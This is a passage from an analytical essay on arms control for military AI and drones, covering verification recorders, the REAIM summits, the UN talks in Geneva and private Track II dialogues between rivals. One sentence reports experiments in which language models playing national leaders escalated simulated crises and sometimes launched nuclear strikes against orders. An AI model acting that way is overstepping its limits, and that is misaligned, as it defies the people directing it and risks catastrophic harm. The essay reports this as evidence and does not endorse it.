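The most informative early experiment would probably be a contest in which an American team builds a recorder and a Chinese team tries to deceive it, and then the teams swap roles. Both would learn which kinds of forgery work before any navy depended on the device. If a recorder failed, the governments would know not to adopt it, but one that withstood academics might still be deceived by an intelligence agency with more money and time.

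Officers would have to settle other questions, because only they know how an operator's console works in combat, how much an old video would tell an enemy, and which boats can switch to autonomous control. They would also have to say how they would act on the results. For example, a captain who learned that a patrol boat's attestation had failed would need orders on how far to stay from it.

### Should AI researchers lead?

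Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control. They argue that agreements between adversaries reduced earlier dangers, but that diplomats and inspectors do not yet have the tools to deal with military AI. Current AI commitments mostly leave developers to check themselves, whereas rival armed forces would need checks that several parties can carry out. Researchers would have to define the dangerous abilities and help decide which parts of a system outsiders could inspect, such as its code, training data or logs.

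Simmons-Edler and colleagues similarly report that armed forces worry about their own lack of AI expertise, while technical experts are under-represented in debates about regulation. As a result, proposed rules often depend on labels such as "fully autonomous" instead of how a system behaves. Such labels do not accurately describe a weapon that can switch between requiring human approval and acting without it during one mission.

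Some of Fujimoto and Benz's evidence has little to do with patrol boats. They cite experiments in which language models playing national leaders escalated simulated crises, and in some cases launched nuclear strikes against orders. Those results are a good reason to keep such models away from nuclear decisions, but they don't show that researchers should lead negotiations. Fujimoto and Benz also suggest limiting the computing power behind military AI because they hypothesize that it is closely related to the danger, though they accept that this needs testing. Such a limit would not address the danger at the reef, because a boat with a small, cheap computer can ram a ship.

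There are several objections to arms control itself. Transparency may expose weaknesses that an enemy can exploit. Some scholars argue that successful agreements can make war more likely by weakening the balance of power, and others argue that agreements can't change conflicting interests. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. States have negotiated for decades without creating a formal system to verify it, partly because laboratories all over the world do similar research for peaceful purposes. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

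Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the danger more urgent and that both sides will have to compromise, but urgency does not make verification possible. A better answer is that the biological precedent is strongest as evidence against checking what a state is developing. Sealed records cover particular attacks that have already happened, so checking them does not require anyone to predict what an AI system will do or to search every laboratory.

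Researchers are well placed to lead the work on tests, recorders and forgery because finding flaws is their job. They have a weaker case for leading decisions about how much a navy should reveal, and only a government can open a test range or hand over a record. Fujimoto and Benz call for researchers and arms control experts to work together.

Secrecy complicates such a partnership. Researchers need access to classified systems to find out whether a method works on a real patrol boat. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that military work can limit what scientists publish and whom they work with abroad. An American engineer who learned how the Navy's boats behave might no longer be allowed to test a recorder with Chinese colleagues. The two countries would probably need one group of researchers to develop the methods openly and another, with security clearances, to try them on each navy's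 boats.

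## Have wider forums and other pairs of rivals done better?

Researchers who work in the open can offer their methods to any government, and there are several forums where many governments discuss military AI. Three summits have attracted officers, officials and scholars from dozens of countries. UN talks on autonomous weapons include the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Private mediators run smaller dialogues. These meetings have produced many principles, but little that would help two navies handle an incident such as a patrol boat's sudden turn.

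### Three summits on responsible use

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Each summit ended with a legally non-binding text that states could endorse.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 or more than 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
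| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 by July | No | No |

The first figure is uncertain. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported more than 60 states at the time, while RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, gives more than 50. The fall in endorsements in 2026 is clearer. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that 85 states attended the summit in Spain but only 35 endorsed its text that day. The official list, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), later grew to 45 states.

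The Seoul text encouraged states to develop confidence-building measures and discuss rigorous test procedures, according to REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*. The A Coruña text has 20 principles on subjects such as human responsibility, chains of command and testing. It also encourages states to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". An independent commission that the first summit set up also wanted a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS notes that the text includes neither of these, though either would have given rivals a reason to keep meeting.

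At A Coruña, China's delegate called for human control of weapons and for the UN to play "its due role", according to a Chinese foreign ministry account translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The account gives no reason for China's decision not to sign. Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*, suggested that the United States did not sign because it wants to protect its lead and its freedom to deploy new weapons, and that China did not because it finds the principles vague and fears that they would preserve the West's advantage. Jin added that both worry about cheating they could not detect. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, similarly spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments see the need for restraint but fear that their adversaries won't show any.

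Fear of cheating is a good reason to avoid binding limits, but a weaker reason to reject a voluntary text with an exception for national security. The United States had endorsed two similar texts, but its government had since changed. ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* says the Trump administration "torpedoed" efforts that the Biden administration had led. China's position is harder to explain. According to Just Security, it had objected in Seoul mainly to wording about human involvement in nuclear decisions. The 2026 text left that subject out and China still did not sign, so it must have had other objections by then.

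Most of the 45 states that did endorse the 2026 text were already on friendly terms. Twenty-four belong to NATO, and another four (Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea) have defence treaties with the United States. Ukraine endorsed it without Russia, Pakistan without India, and the Philippines without China. Greece and Turkey, which have long disputed the airspace over the Aegean, both endorsed the text, but it does not commit them to discussing their drones with each other.

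A summit can still be useful to rivals that don't sign anything. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that its staff met the Tsinghua experts in connection with A Coruña and discussed confidence-building measures. But HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) lists France, Britain, Singapore, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia as taking part in a closed-door expert session there, and no two of these states are military rivals.

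### Consensus in Geneva

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons include the main rivals. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. A group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017.

Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations. On Brookings' podcast, R. David Edelman, who once served on a similar UN group on cybersecurity, compares such groups to Track II talks because governments can ignore what the experts propose. But delegates in Geneva usually speak on instructions from their governments.

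Independent technical experts mostly advise the delegates. At UN consultations in New York in May 2025, specialists gave briefings on technical, legal and other questions, then discussed them with delegates from 96 states. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe these meetings in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. They also report that the UN has created a 40-member scientific panel to study AI's opportunities and risks, but only in non-military uses.

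Some of the group's seemingly technical disputes are about which weapons a future agreement would cover. India, Japan and Singapore want to define an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets. Suppose an officer ashore marks five ships as hostile, and an armed boat chooses one and attacks it. The boat selected and engaged the target, but the officer identified it, so the boat might fall outside that definition. Most other states would leave out "identify". In another dispute, China, Russia and the United States all insisted on keeping the word "lethal", although most states feared that this would exempt weapons that only injure people or damage property. Rivals can evidently agree without trusting each other when they all want fewer of their weapons restricted.

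The group has agreed on a few principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2025 most states also accepted the Dutch chair's proposed phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". It has more support than any definition in the American and Chinese glossaries, partly because it leaves so much open. Austria and Pakistan think the law already requires such control and judgment, while the United States considers them useful guidance. Russia has shown less interest in the subject. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in 2023 that human control was the priority for many delegations but Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

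The group's mandate was due to end in 2026, so the review conference that November had to decide what came next. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. According to Løvold, who is sharply critical of the result, a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Its supporters then made repeated concessions on wording to win over Russia and the United States. At about two o'clock on the last morning, they were offering to "negotiate" an instrument of unsettled legal force that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and an hour and a half later both had been removed. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations.

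The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. JURIST reports that the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the international Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss are right that Russia will remain in the talks, but Russia can also block the final text.

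Supporters of a treaty could avoid the veto by moving to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, or by negotiating outside the UN, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, but the United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained. A treaty backed by that majority could restrain many armed forces, but probably not the ones most likely to meet at the reef.

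The General Assembly also arranged three days of informal talks on military AI in general, held in Geneva in June 2026. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that participants considered ideas ranging from information exchanges to a ban on AI in targeting. Russia rejected anything binding, and the United States did not attend. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that these talks could grow into a single permanent forum, but predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make this difficult.

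### Smaller talks in private

Mediators can hold meetings where participants do not have to defend a public position. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems* came out of two years of consultations between American, Chinese and other experts. The experts included academics and former officials with experience in weapons design, intelligence, diplomacy and law, and some had taken part in UN meetings on advanced weapons. The Centre says it wanted a discreet process that could find common ground before AI-enabled weapons became too common to limit.

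The mix of people was promising, because a weapons designer can tell a diplomat whether a proposed limit makes technical sense. But the Centre says only that the experts agreed that considering restrictions like those in the draft could make military systems safer, which is weaker than agreeing to the restrictions. The Centre does not list Russia among the countries that took part. Privacy may have made the discussion more candid, but it also keeps outsiders from learning which limits the Chinese and American experts supported and whether officials in either country took them up.

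The Centre's later talks with Chinese and European experts came closer to the problem at the reef. In one scenario, an AI system that advises commanders mistakes a civilian vessel for something else. According to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts worried that agencies and countries had no standard way to communicate after such an error. They recommended timely contact about incidents and wanted defence officials to attend future meetings as observers, but they did not draft a procedure. There is also less pressure to produce one, because Chinese and European warships meet much less often than Chinese and American warships do.

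Russian experts did join a different private dialogue. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) describes how two organisations brought them together with American, Chinese, British and French experts from 2022 to 2024, in four in-person meetings and several online conferences. Contact therefore continued during the war in Ukraine. But the discussions were about AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, so they provide no evidence about how Russia and the West would handle a collision between drones.

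### Russia and NATO, India and Pakistan

There is little evidence that these rivals have contacts specifically about drones. American and Russian officials telephoned each other after the MQ-9 collision in 2023, but the agreement reviewed by their navies leaves out drones. Bruun and colleagues mention no separate American-Russian or Indian-Pakistani talks on drones in their account of military AI diplomacy in 2025, but they concentrate on multilateral meetings and could have missed a private channel.

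Poland had a useful exchange with Russia's ally Belarus on the night of 9–10 September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Belarus said it had warned Poland and Lithuania that drones were coming, and Poland's most senior officer, General Wiesław Kukuła, confirmed receiving the warning. This was military-to-military contact about particular drones while they were still in the air, which is what the captain at the reef would need. Belarus's tracking of the drones could not settle why they had come. Poland believed that Russia had sent them deliberately, while Russia denied targeting Poland and offered to discuss the matter with the Polish defence ministry.

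India and Pakistan used hundreds of drones against each other during four days of fighting in May 2025. The fighting stopped after the two armies' directors of military operations agreed by telephone on 10 May to end all firing and military action on land, at sea and in the air. Their existing line of communication worked in a crisis. The announcement covered drones only as part of military action in general, so it is not evidence of a separate understanding about them.

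An older agreement between India and Pakistan has a gap like the one in the American and Chinese memorandum. Since 1991 the two countries have promised to keep combat aircraft at least 10 kilometres from each other's airspace. The text lists fighters, bombers, reconnaissance aircraft, jet trainers and armed helicopters, but does not mention uncrewed aircraft. A surveillance drone might count as a reconnaissance aircraft, or the two governments might argue about whether it does, as Washington and Beijing argued about the underwater glider.

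At the UN, Pakistan supports stronger rules on autonomous weapons than India does. In 2025, Pakistan and 41 other states said they were ready to move towards negotiations, while India had doubts about the wording on human control. But India has the larger military budget, so Pakistan would gain from limits on both countries' weapons even if it did not want better relations. Its support for limits is therefore weak evidence of peaceful intentions towards India.

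### Norms among states that already agree

So far, wider forums have mainly built norms among states that already agree, and have done little for trust between rivals. The 2023 summit is the best evidence against this, since both the United States and China endorsed its text. But that text was modest, and the two countries did not both endorse the more ambitious texts of later summits.

China's behaviour in late 2024 suggests that a state will sometimes accept a principle in talks with a single rival after rejecting a broader version of it at a summit. In September China refused to endorse the Seoul text, largely because of the nuclear wording, but in November Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul text went further because it also covered actions that inform such a decision, such as Stanislav Petrov's in 1983. China may also have wanted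 something from Washington that the other states in Seoul could not offer. The comparison therefore does not prove that two governments always agree more easily than sixty.

Norms shared only by friendly states could still make the sea safer. If Japan, the Philippines and Australia programmed their crewless boats to give the same signal when they lost their radio link, a Chinese captain would have one signal to learn instead of three. But someone would have to explain the signal to the Chinese navy, and the A Coruña text does not provide for a regular meeting where that could happen.
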